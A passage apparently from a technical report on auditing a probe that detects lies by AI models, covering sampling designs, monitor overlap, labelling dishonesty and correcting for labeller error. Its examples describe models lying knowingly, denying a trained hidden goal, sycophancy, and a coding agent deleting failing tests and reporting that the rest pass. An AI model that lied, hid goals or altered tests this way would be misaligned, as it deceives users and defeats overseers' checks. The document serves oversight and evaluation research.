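If the scores are unrelated to which transcripts are dishonest, uneven sampling makes the estimate worse. Xia and colleagues measured how much a poor signal hurts in their fine-tuning audits, whose sealed records were described earlier. They ranked the steps of a 100-step training run by how unusual the reported training error and update size were. The 15 most unusual steps formed a suspicious stratum. The auditor planned to make about 80% of the checks there, aiming for a 90% chance of selecting at least one manipulated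 step.

| Manipulation | Manipulated steps in suspicious stratum | Checks, uniform sampling | Checks, stratified sampling | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the last case, the auditor had to check all 15 suspicious steps, found no manipulation, and then had to check 31 of the other 85. The comparison is somewhat idealised because the researchers used their knowledge of the manipulated steps to calculate how many checks each design needed. A real auditor would not know in advance which row applied.

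An auditor can work out the possible loss before labelling anything. If w is the weight of each sampled transcript, Kish's effective sample size is:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

For the Neyman sample of 10,000, this gives an effective size of about 6,900. If lies were equally common in all three bands, the sample would be as precise as a simple random sample of 6,900. The standard error would be about 1,520, compared with 1,260 for a simple random sample of 10,000. That is a modest risk for the chance of reducing it to 700. The allocation by expected lies has an effective size of only about 1,360, so it would increase the standard error much more if the scores were uninformative.

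Dobi and colleagues show this number on their dashboards. It is useful as a warning about uneven weights, but it doesn't measure how precise the estimate is when the score predicts dishonesty. In the invented month, the Neyman sample actually gives an estimate about as precise as 33,000 randomly sampled labels would.

### Length, product, language, complaints and a second monitor

Text length is a promising signal that takes no extra work to collect. The failures of Google's cyber-misuse probes on long prompts are one reason to use it, and Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar pattern in a different task. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It missed 45% of the remote jobs among the shortest fifth of postings and 63% among the longest fifth. It tended to catch remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top,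 and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it only once. A probe could similarly miss a brief lie in a long agent run.

But the number of missed lies in a stratum matters more for sampling than the miss rate. Farahat also sorted the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to label them remote, given other facts about the job. In the lowest group, the model missed 73% of the remote jobs, but those misses were only 2% of the total. In the highest group, it missed 53%, but those misses were 28% of the total because far more of the jobs there were remote. An auditor who knows that the probe works badly in one language should also ask how much the model is used in that language and how often it lies there.

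Product and language are most useful when the developer wants a separate result for each product or language. A single sample can provide these results, just as Dobi and colleagues use the same daily draw to calculate results by part of the app, viewer's country and age of the content. But small groups need a minimum number of labels. A language with 1% of the traffic gets about 100 labels in a simple random sample of 10,000, and if none is dishonest, the language's elusion rate could still be about 3%.

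Staff should probably read transcripts that users complain about anyway. If they read every unflagged one, those transcripts form a stratum with no sampling error. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of honesty, though, because users cannot report a lie they believed. At Pinterest, the estimated share of views going to violating content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

Disagreement between the probe and a second monitor may be the best signal. If another model reads the text and flags a transcript that the probe passed, that transcript is more likely to contain a lie than the rest of the pool, so the auditor can put such transcripts in a separate stratum. The drawback is that the second model has to read all the traffic, or at least a large random part of it.

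Combining all these signals produces too many strata. Five products, ten languages, three lengths and three score bands make 450 combinations, which leaves about 22 labels for each in a sample of 10,000. Liu cites advice to use no more than about six or seven strata, or at most five to ten, and suggests merging strata that have no positives. Broad score bands also make it easier to combine data from several months, because fewer transcripts change bands when the developer retrains the probe.

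### Estimating misses from the overlap of two monitors

Two monitors also seem to offer a way to estimate the missed count without a random sample. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. The auditor can treat the lies each monitor caught as the two catches. If the probe caught A lies, the second monitor caught B and both caught C of the same ones, then the capture–recapture estimate is:

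total number of lies = A × B ÷ C

The lies that the second monitor caught serve as a test set for the probe. The probe caught a share C ÷ B of them, and the estimate assumes that it caught the same share of all lies. This assumption fails if some lies are hard for both monitors to detect.

Suppose the month contains 10,000 obvious lies and 10,000 subtle ones. Each monitor catches 90% of the obvious lies and 10% of the subtle ones, and within each type the monitors' mistakes are independent.

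| | Obvious lies | Subtle lies | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Caught by the probe | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught by the second monitor | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught by both | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 12,200 |

The estimate implies that the probe missed about 2,200 lies, a miss rate of 18%, but the probe actually missed 10,000, or 50%. The two monitors often flag the same lies because those lies are easy for both to detect, and the formula gives a lower estimate of the remaining lies when this overlap is high.

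Staff who could sort the caught lies into the two types would get the right total by estimating each type separately and adding the results. But they would have to know which types matter, and they would still miss the lies that neither monitor ever catches. Another 50,000 of those in the month would leave every count unchanged. The estimate can also be too high if the monitors specialise in different lies and so rarely catch the same ones. Two monitors trained on similar examples seem more likely to miss the same lies than to specialise in different ones.

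The impossibility result of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari implies that labels on transcripts that at least one monitor flagged cannot put an upper limit on the number of lies both monitors missed. The labels can still give a minimum for the number the probe missed, which is 1,800 in the example because the second monitor caught that many lies that the probe did not. The auditor still needs a random sample of the transcripts that neither monitor flagged to estimate the other 8,200 lies, which both missed.

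### When many transcripts come from one user

One customer running an automated agent can produce a large part of a month's traffic, and the agent's transcripts may all contain the same lie. The formulas in the previous section still apply to a simple random sample. If the customer produced a fifth of the unflagged pool, about a fifth of the sample will come from that customer.

The problem arises when the auditor first selects users and then reads several transcripts from each, perhaps because a privacy agreement covers only certain accounts. Transcripts from the same account tend to resemble each other, as messages from one conversation do. The design effect measures by how much this increases the variance. If the auditor reads m transcripts per account and the accounts are about the same size, it is:

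design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation in dishonesty between transcripts from the same account. It is 0 if lies are unrelated to the account and 1 if each account's transcripts are either all dishonest or all honest. Suppose the auditor reads ten transcripts from each of 300 accounts and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 3,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 810 independent labels would.

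An upper bound that holds for any arrangement of lies must allow for ρ = 1. If none of the 3,000 transcripts is dishonest, the auditor has shown only that 300 randomly chosen accounts contain no obvious concentration of lies. The upper bound on the missed count is then about 98,000, compared with about 9,900 if the 3,000 transcripts had been drawn individually. If the auditor has to select accounts, reading one or two transcripts from many accounts is much better than reading many from a few. Very large customers should have their own strata, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the sample includes them.

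### Combining the bands into one upper bound

The simplest safe method is to calculate an exact upper bound for each band and add them up. As with the separate bounds on caught and missed lies, the auditor has to divide the 5% risk of error among the bands. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) splits the permitted risk in the same way when checking whether a method for producing substitute datasets is reliable. The drawback is that the auditor assumes the worst in every band at once.

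With proportional allocation, the auditor can instead ignore the bands and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound as for a simple random sample. This is safe because fixing each band's share of the sample makes an unusually low number of lies no more likely than under simple random sampling. This method does not work for Neyman or equal allocation, where lies in different bands have different weights.

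Choi and colleagues use a third method, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of the weighted estimate directly and also holds for any arrangement. The bound is tightest under proportional allocation. But it doesn't get tighter when lies are rare, so it suits a benchmark with 80% accuracy much better than an honesty audit. With 10,000 labels, the one-sided bound is 1.2 percentage points, or about 121,000 transcripts.

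The next table compares these methods on typical results from 10,000 labels in the three-band month, where the true missed count is 1,614.

| Allocation and method | Lies found | Upper bound on missed count | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, normal approximation | 14, 1 and 0 by band | about 2,000 | 16% |
| Neyman, risk split equally among bands | 14, 1 and 0 by band | about 10,000 | 50% |
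| Neyman, 4% risk for bottom band and 0.5% for each of the others | 14, 1 and 0 by band | about 9,200 | 48% |
| Proportional, treated as one sample | 2 in total | about 6,200 | 38% |
| Proportional, Hoeffding | 2 in total | about 123,000 | 92% |

The first row's apparent advantage relies on the standard error that is too small when the bottom band has no finds. Among the rows that use exact methods, the proportional sample has the lowest bound, even though its estimate is much less precise. Liu prefers an approximate method, the stratified Wilson interval, which adds a small allowance to the count in each stratum. In simulations with five strata, its 95% intervals contained the true value slightly more than 95% of the time, while the normal approximation performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Like Webber's method, the Wilson interval is better suited to internal monitoring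 than to giving others a guarantee.

A developer who needs both a precise estimate and a strong guarantee can plan two samples. The auditor first draws 10,000 transcripts proportionally and calculates the upper bound from those alone. The auditor then labels another 1,300 transcripts from the top band and 2,000 from the middle band. Combining the two samples reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 1,260 to about 620, and the bound from the first sample remains valid.

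## Labelling the sample without relying on the probe

Every calculation so far assumes that the labeller, the person or model who reads the sampled transcripts, can tell which ones are dishonest. This is often hard. The labeller can usually check whether a statement is false, but must also judge whether the model believed it was false. The labeller must do this without using the probe's scores, because otherwise the labels would repeat the probe's mistakes.

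### What counts as dishonest

This audit counts a transcript as dishonest if the model states something that it believes, at that point in the conversation, to be false. This applies even if the statement happens to be true or the model does not intend to mislead anyone. A sincere mistake does not count, however much harm it does.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program and report whether its 50 tests pass. The next table shows four cases that a labeller must tell apart.

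| Category | What happened | What the model wrote | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A faulty tool reported 50 passes, although two tests had failed | "All 50 tests pass" | No |
| Knowing falsehood | The tool reported two failures | "All 50 tests pass" | Yes |
| Misleading truth | The tool reported two failures, and the agent deleted those two tests | "All 48 tests pass" | No, but counted separately |
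| Role-play | The user asked for a story about a programmer who hides two failures | A character says "All 50 tests pass" | No |

An error and a knowing falsehood can use the same words and differ only in what the agent had reason to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test set for honesty, separates the two by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs as well as with the facts. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest, so a low error rate is not evidence of a low rate of lying.

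Researchers differ on what counts as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues labelled lies with a judge model instructed to count omissions, exaggerations and misleading truths. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading truths. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (2025) counts false answers that the user asked for and false statements that a model makes when temporarily confused about something it generally knows. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, which rules out temporary confusion.

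The choice of definition can change the result more than sampling error does. If a sample of 3,000 from the invented month contains three knowing falsehoods and six misleading truths, the estimated missed count is 9,900 under the narrow definition and 29,700 under the broad one. To calculate a miss rate under the broad definition, staff would also have to count the misleading truths in the flagged transcripts. The simplest solution is to use the definition the developer trained the probe on and report the other categories separately.

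### Three grounds for saying what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something.

1. **Evidence in the context.** The conversation clearly establishes the fact, as when a tool reports two failed tests.
2. **Neutral questioning.** The conversation contains some pressure that would be expected, given the model's training, to make it say something false. With the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model states the opposite with high probability. The changed conversation must not contain a different incentive.
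3. **Known training.** The model does well on training data that it could not have learned without taking in the fact. This covers common knowledge as well as beliefs that researchers instil on purpose.

A labeller can identify a lie from the transcript alone if the evidence is in the context or, in practice, if the lie contradicts a well-known fact. Identifying other lies, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call introspective, requires knowledge about the model. Examples are a false claim not to know something and the false denial of a hidden goal in the test described earlier, where two versions of a model used identical words.

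The same statement from the same model may need different labels in different conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. The researchers suggest that in free-tier conversations the model may, in a sense, believe it has no hidden goal, which would make its denial there honest. A labeller therefore needs the system prompt and evidence about what the model believes in that kind of conversation. The researchers' probe rarely flagged the free-tier denials, which fits their interpretation, but an auditor testing a probe cannot use that probe's scores as evidence.

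### Why confident labels are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher must know what the model believes and what it wants. Biologists can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know it wants food or safety. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if anything, and a chatbot takes few actions besides writing text.

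Behaviour can mislead people without being planned, which makes the sample harder to label. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned from data biased against certain nationalities to summarise loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been hiding information deliberately, or it may have just picked up a habit.

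Role-play also makes labelling harder. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but surrounded the lie with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

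A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was closer to an error than to a lie.

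Labelling knowing falsehoods avoids part of the problem, because the labeller no longer has to prove that the model had a plan or an intention. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but note that similar difficulties remain. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a model asserts anything when it writes fiction, and a model's beliefs still vary with context. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who chose to label knowing falsehoods, say this avoids many but not all of the problems.

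The Anthropic team called lie detection research "fraught" and was not always sure of its own labels, even in simplified settings. The team still thinks developers can reasonably aim to detect statements that a model knows are false. These are the falsehoods that someone with access to the model could, in principle, detect without outside knowledge.

Cooney and colleagues also favour further work, but they describe a circularity that no definition removes. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only confirm lies that some method can already detect. An audit has the same limit. If a lie leaves no trace in the text, the logs or the model's other answers, the labeller will mark it as honest, and the count of missed lies will be too low.

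An auditor is still in a better position than someone trying to prove strategic deception. Many live transcripts come from agents, and Smith and colleagues note that an agent's actions can contradict its words in a way that a chatbot's usually cannot. But the audit report still has to explain how the labels were made. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that the workshop's participants, about 25 researchers, agreed almost unanimously that any serious work on deception detection must explain how it establishes ground truth.

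### A labelling procedure

The following procedure would suit a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts from the invented month.

1. The auditor adds 300 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, shuffles all 3,300 and removes the probe scores, flags and score bands.
2. Two labellers read each transcript independently. They see the system prompt, the tool calls and results, and any written reasoning.
3. Each labeller lists the factual claims the model made and checks them against the tool logs or outside sources.
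4. Each labeller chooses one label (honest, error, knowing falsehood, misleading truth, role-play or undecidable) and quotes the passage that supports it.
5. If either labeller suspects a lie but the transcript does not show what the model believed, the auditor questions the model again, as described below.
6. A third labeller settles disagreements without knowing who chose which label, and may also choose "undecidable".

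Hiding the probe's decision matters because a labeller who knows that the probe passed a transcript may give the model the benefit of the doubt. Including flagged transcripts also helps keep labellers alert. At an elusion rate of 0.1%, someone who read only unflagged transcripts would see one lie in every thousand. Mixing in the 300 flagged transcripts, about 30 of which are dishonest, raises this to about one in a hundred. The auditor leaves the flagged transcripts out when estimating the missed count.

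The rules that Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote for their judge model are a useful starting point for checking claims against logs. If the log contains no result for a tool call, any result the model reports from that call is invented. Presenting data as current counts as a false claim if the tool marked the data as out of date. An accurate report of what someone else claimed is truthful even if the claim is false. But the judge decides only whether the model asserted something false. A labeller who finds an invented citation in live traffic must still determine whether the model knew it was invented.

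Written reasoning can support a label of "knowing falsehood", for example when the model writes that it will hide the two failures, but the absence of such reasoning is not evidence of honesty. Smith and colleagues warn that labelling from the reasoning alone would treat every lie the model did not plan in writing as honest.

A second reading helps only as far as the two labellers make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of lies independently, both will miss only 4%. If the same lies are hard for both, the share missed by both could stay close to 20%, and the third labeller, who only settles disagreements, would never see those transcripts. At ten minutes per reading, the 6,600 readings take 1,100 hours.

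### Asking the model again

To find out whether a suspected lie was an error, the auditor can ask the same model version the question again, removing only the incentive to answer falsely. A different version may have different knowledge. The auditor should keep the documents and tool results from the original conversation and try several wordings.

A single answer is not enough, because a model's answers vary at random. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. With that result, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model gives this answer at least 74% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The answer could still vary, so the auditor should also rerun the original conversation. If the model gives the false answer in nine of ten reruns with the pressure and in none without it, chance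 is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Re-asking can make a lie look like an error if the neutral question does not remove the reason for lying. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Marks, Nanda and co-authors, 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about topics politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts. An auditor who re-asked ten times and took the majority answer would probably label the false statement an honest error.

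The opposite mistake happens when the new conversation leaves out something the model relied on. Suppose a system prompt gives a shop's opening time as nine, and the model tells a customer so. Without that prompt, the model might say ten, so the original answer would look like a lie. Personas can have a similar effect. Hopkins and colleagues note that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in that role.

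Asking about the disputed fact is also better than asking whether the model lied. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models about hidden behaviours that none of them had been trained to show, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about each behaviour, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models.

Questions about a model's own reasons may have no reliable answer. Hopkins and colleagues gave models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong one. Some models chose the starred option and justified it without mentioning the star. The justification was false, but the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. A labeller should mark such a case undecidable unless there is other evidence.

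The auditor may also miss introspective lies that look completely ordinary, because it re-asks only when a labeller is suspicious. It can partly correct for this by also re-asking about claims in a random subset of the transcripts that both labellers considered honest. But if it checks 300 of these and finds no contradictions, up to 1% of such transcripts could still contain a lie that re-asking would expose. In the invented month, 1% is about 98,000 transcripts.

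### How far labels move

Three studies checked their own or other researchers' labels and got very different results.

| Labels | Checked against | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First labels by Hopkins and colleagues | GPT-5, with access to the ground truth | about 25% overall, 46% for self-sycophancy |
| Labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a public test set, checked by Cooney and colleagues | A model trained not to refuse questions | 13% of "honest" labels, 34% of "lying" labels |
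| Final labels by Hollinsworth and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, with written rules | 0.74% (95% interval 0.57–0.99%) |

Many of the changes in the Hopkins study involved sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against its own belief, and self-sycophancy, in which it favours its own earlier output. The first labels treated a change of answer towards the user's opinion as a lie. Suppose that adding the opinion makes a model change 10% of its answers towards the user's view and 10% away from it. There is no net shift towards the user's view, but the rule would still label every change towards it as a lie.

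Some of GPT-5's corrections may also have been wrong. Its labels matched a human labeller's on 60–100% of transcripts, depending on the category, but each category had only five or ten transcripts. Agreement on eight out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from 44% to 97%.

The Liars' Bench labels depended on an answer key for questions about hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the questions in the underlying set may have a wrong or ambiguous key. A model that answers such a question correctly can appear to be lying.

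The 0.74% is so low partly because the labels had already passed a strict filter, which kept only 208,145 of the 455,899 examples Hollinsworth and colleagues generated. They had also designed the examples so that the transcript would show whether the model was lying, while Hopkins and colleagues often had to infer beliefs by comparing conversations. The figure also measures agreement with another model, Claude Fable 5, so it would not include any mistakes that model shared with the models used for filtering.

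An auditor cannot discard more than half of the sample for being hard to label, so labelling error rates on live traffic will probably be above 0.74%, though false reports of tool results should be much easier to label than sycophancy. Even a 0.74% error rate is a serious problem when lies are rare. If labellers wrongly called that share of honest transcripts dishonest, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 22 false positives and only three real lies. The estimate therefore needs a correction for labelling mistakes.

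### Counting the undecidable transcripts

Claude Fable 5 had two verdicts for cases it could not settle. "Unverifiable" meant that the fact needed to check the claim was unavailable, and "ambiguous" mainly meant that the claim was checkable but the model still could not decide. The distinction is also useful in an audit, because better logs may resolve an unverifiable case, while an ambiguous one may need a clearer rule.

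Researchers testing a probe can leave out unclear cases. In their test on politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood and used only those below 10 or above 90. But in an audit, leaving out unclear cases has almost the same effect as counting them as honest. If the labellers find three lies in the sample of 3,000 and mark 12 transcripts undecidable, the elusion rate is 3 ÷ 2,988 without those 12 and 3 ÷ 3,000 with them counted as honest, and both are about 0.1%.

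The auditor should instead calculate the result with the undecidable transcripts counted as honest, then again with them counted as dishonest.

| Undecidable transcripts counted as dishonest | Estimated missed count | Estimated miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 50% | 72% |
| 6 of 12 | 29,700 | 75% | 84% |
| All 12 | 49,500 | 83% | 88% |

Only 0.4% of the sample was undecidable, but counting those transcripts as dishonest multiplies the missed count by five. A larger sample would not close this gap, because about the same proportion of it would be undecidable. The auditor needs more evidence about each undecidable transcript, especially when the target is strict. Showing that the miss rate is at most 10% by reading 26,700 transcripts requires finding no lies in them, so a single undecidable transcript could prevent the probe from passing.

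Flagged transcripts that staff can't label also widen the range. If staff were unsure about another 2,000 flags, the probe might have caught 12,000 lies instead of 10,000. The lowest estimate of the miss rate would be 9,900 ÷ 21,900, or 45%. The highest would remain 83%, which comes from counting the uncertain flags as honest and the uncertain unflagged transcripts as dishonest.

### When the labeller and the probe miss the same lies

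A random sample can include lies the probe missed, but the audit counts only those the labellers recognise. Suppose the probe missed 9,900 lies in the invented month and the labellers can recognise only 2,000 of them. The audit will then, on average, estimate 2,000 missed lies and a miss rate of 17% instead of 50%. Reading more transcripts would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not correct the bias.

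The error could also make a later audit overstate the probe's performance. If the developer retrained the probe to catch those 2,000 lies, the same labellers would find almost no lies in the unflagged pool, but the true miss rate would still be 7,900 ÷ 19,900, or 40%.

A model is a risky labeller if it has the same gaps as the model it is judging. Hollinsworth and colleagues assumed that monitors built on Chinese models would not flag false answers to politically sensitive questions, so they took the labels for their test on those questions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share those models' censorship. Other tools that read the model's activations are also risky, since they may miss the same lies as the probe. One proposal from the FAR.AI workshop was to ask a model follow-up questions and apply a lie detector to the answers. That may be a good way to monitor a model, but if an auditor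 used the probe as the detector, the labels would depend on the probe being audited.

Human labellers can share a probe's weaknesses too. A linear probe may miss one short lie in a very long transcript, and a tired reader may skip over it as well. Checking every claim against the log helps, because the labeller doesn't have to notice that something looks suspicious. Combining human labellers with models from different developers also helps.

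To test whether labellers miss the same lies as the probe, the auditor can mix into the sample transcripts with known lies that the probe scored below its threshold, for example from the developer's test sets. Lies that the probe flagged are less suitable because they may also be easier for labellers to recognise. If labellers find 95% of the flagged lies but only 40% of the ones the probe missed, 40% is the better estimate of the share they find in the unflagged pool.

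## Correcting the estimate for labelling mistakes

Labelling an honest transcript as dishonest makes the probe look worse than it is, while overlooking a lie makes it look better. How often these mistakes happen depends on the labeller's specificity, which is the share of honest transcripts labelled correctly, and its sensitivity, which is the share of dishonest transcripts labelled correctly.

### Why false alarms dominate

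Suppose the elusion rate in the invented month is 0.02%. The probe has then missed 1,980 lies, a miss rate of 17%. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts contains about two lies and 9,998 honest transcripts. A labeller with 99.9% specificity calls about ten of the honest ones dishonest. If the labeller also finds both lies, the auditor has 12 dishonest labels. Without correction, these give an estimate of 11,880 missed lies and a miss rate of 54%. A larger sample would not fix this, because the number of false alarms grows with the sample. With 100,000 transcripts, the labeller would find about 20 lies and raise about 100 false alarms.

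Even 99.9% specificity is hard to achieve, because models make honest errors that look like lies. If 1% of unflagged transcripts contain such an error and the labeller mistakes one in ten of them for a lie, specificity falls to 99.9%. An automated labeller could do much worse if it checked only whether statements were false. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, used language models to grade what one AI agent told another while trying to influence it. The graders counted a statement as a false claim if the scenario's documents contradicted it. The researchers also asked the agent afterwards whether it had said anything it believed to be false. A labeller that checked only the documents would label every honest error a lie, which in this example would add about 100 false alarms to the two real finds.

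An auditor cannot use the share of a labeller's flags that proved wrong in another study in place of specificity, because that share depends on how common the problem was in that study. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners, which are language models instructed to look for a particular flaw in a transcript. One scanner, which looked for agents that had access to the answers, had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%, and 39% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about one transcript in eight had the flaw. At an elusion rate of 0.02%, fewer than one in a thousand flags from a labeller with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

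### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows how often the labeller makes mistakes can subtract their average effect. Let p be the true elusion rate, q the share of the sample that the labeller calls dishonest, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The dishonest labels consist of lies that the labeller recognised and honest transcripts that the labeller got wrong:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

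Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it the same way for language models that judge other models' output. In the example, q is 0.12%, Sp is 99.9% and Se is 100%, so the corrected elusion rate is 0.02%, which matches the true rate.

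The corrected estimate is right on average if the auditor knows both error rates exactly, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It can still be far off in a single audit, because the auditor subtracts the expected ten false alarms from a count that varies by chance.

| Dishonest labels among 10,000 | Missed count, uncorrected | Missed count, corrected |
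|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 7,900 | about −2,000 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 0 |
| 12 | about 11,900 | about 2,000 |
| 16 | about 15,800 | about 5,900 |

The sample has a 24% chance of producing nine or fewer dishonest labels, which would make the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and sets negative results to zero. In the example, an honesty audit that set negative estimates to zero would report no missed lies about 35% of the time, even though the probe missed 1,980.

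In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the error rates, using calibration transcripts for which the correct label is already known. With m₁ dishonest and m₀ honest calibration transcripts and a sample of n, an approximation from Choi and colleagues gives:

variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q) ÷ n + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term reflects chance in the sample and the other two reflect uncertainty about the labeller. In the example, the first term alone gives a standard error of about 3,400 missed lies, compared with 1,400 for a perfect labeller. If the auditor uses 1,000 honest calibration transcripts, the last term alone gives a standard error of about 9,900.

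That uncertainty is so large because the labeller makes only one false alarm on average in 1,000 honest transcripts. The auditor has a 37% chance of seeing none, and would then assume perfect specificity and report a miss rate of 54%. The auditor also has an 18% chance of seeing two, which would make the corrected count of missed lies about −7,900. To reduce the standard error from this source to 1,000 missed lies, the auditor would need about 98,000 honest calibration transcripts, almost ten times the size of the audit sample.

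*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, which happens when a labeller can hardly tell the two kinds of transcript apart. In the invented month, the denominator is large enough, at 0.999, but the correction is still unreliable because its numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

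*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which the denominator is zero. The automated quality gate for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A gate that never reports a defect has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the gate's output contains no information about how many defects there are.

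### Reading every apparent miss again

Carefully rereading every apparent miss takes much less work than measuring specificity precisely. An expert with more time and all the available logs checks each transcript that the first labeller called dishonest. In the example, that means 12 careful readings instead of 98,000 calibration transcripts. If the expert confirms both lies and rejects all ten false alarms, the estimate returns to 0.02%. If the expert mistakenly confirms one false alarm, the estimated miss rate is 23%, which is too high but far better than 54%.

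Since the expert removes false alarms, the first labeller should report anything suspicious. Mohl and colleagues tested one way to do this with their scanners for access to answers, counting a transcript as flagged if either of two models flagged it. Compared with the better model alone, this raised sensitivity from 70% to 75% but lowered specificity from 84% to 80%. At 80% specificity, an expert would have to check about 2,000 transcripts from a sample of 10,000, so an honesty audit needs a more selective first reading.

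The expert can also reject real lies. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues asked a verifier to refute each of 147 suspected defects, and 85 were confirmed. A check this strict removes many false alarms, but may also remove real problems that are hard to prove. If the first labeller finds 80% of the lies and the expert confirms 95% of those, the whole procedure has a sensitivity of 76%.

The second reading cannot catch lies that the first labeller overlooked, because the expert never sees those transcripts. If the first labeller finds 80% of lies, the estimate leaves out about 400 of the 1,980 lies that the probe missed, on average, even if the expert makes no mistakes. The expert could also read some of the transcripts that the first labeller called honest, but a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of containing an overlooked lie.

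### Dividing the bound by sensitivity

Once the second reading has removed the false alarms, the share of transcripts labelled dishonest is Se × p. The auditor can therefore calculate the exact upper bound for that share and divide it by the sensitivity. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this works even if the auditor knows only a floor, a value that the sensitivity never falls below:

upper bound on missed count = N₀ × (upper bound on share labelled dishonest) ÷ sensitivity floor

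If the labels are perfect, the auditor has to read about 11,900 unflagged transcripts without finding a lie to rule out a miss rate above 20%. This rises to about 14,800 if the labelling is only known to catch at least 80% of lies.

| Miss rate to establish | Perfect labels | Sensitivity at least 80% | Sensitivity at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | about 3,000 | about 3,700 | about 5,900 |
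| At most 20% | about 11,900 | about 14,800 | about 23,700 |
| At most 10% | about 26,700 | about 33,400 | about 53,400 |
| At most 5% | about 56,400 | about 70,400 | about 112,700 |

False alarms that survive the second reading can only raise the bound, so it remains valid but becomes less useful. The proof also assumes that the labeller's mistakes on different transcripts are independent, and that the floor on the labeller's detection rate holds for every dishonest transcript in the pool. If labellers find 95% of obvious lies and 40% of subtle ones, the safe floor is 40%, even if they found 80% of the lies in a mixed test set.

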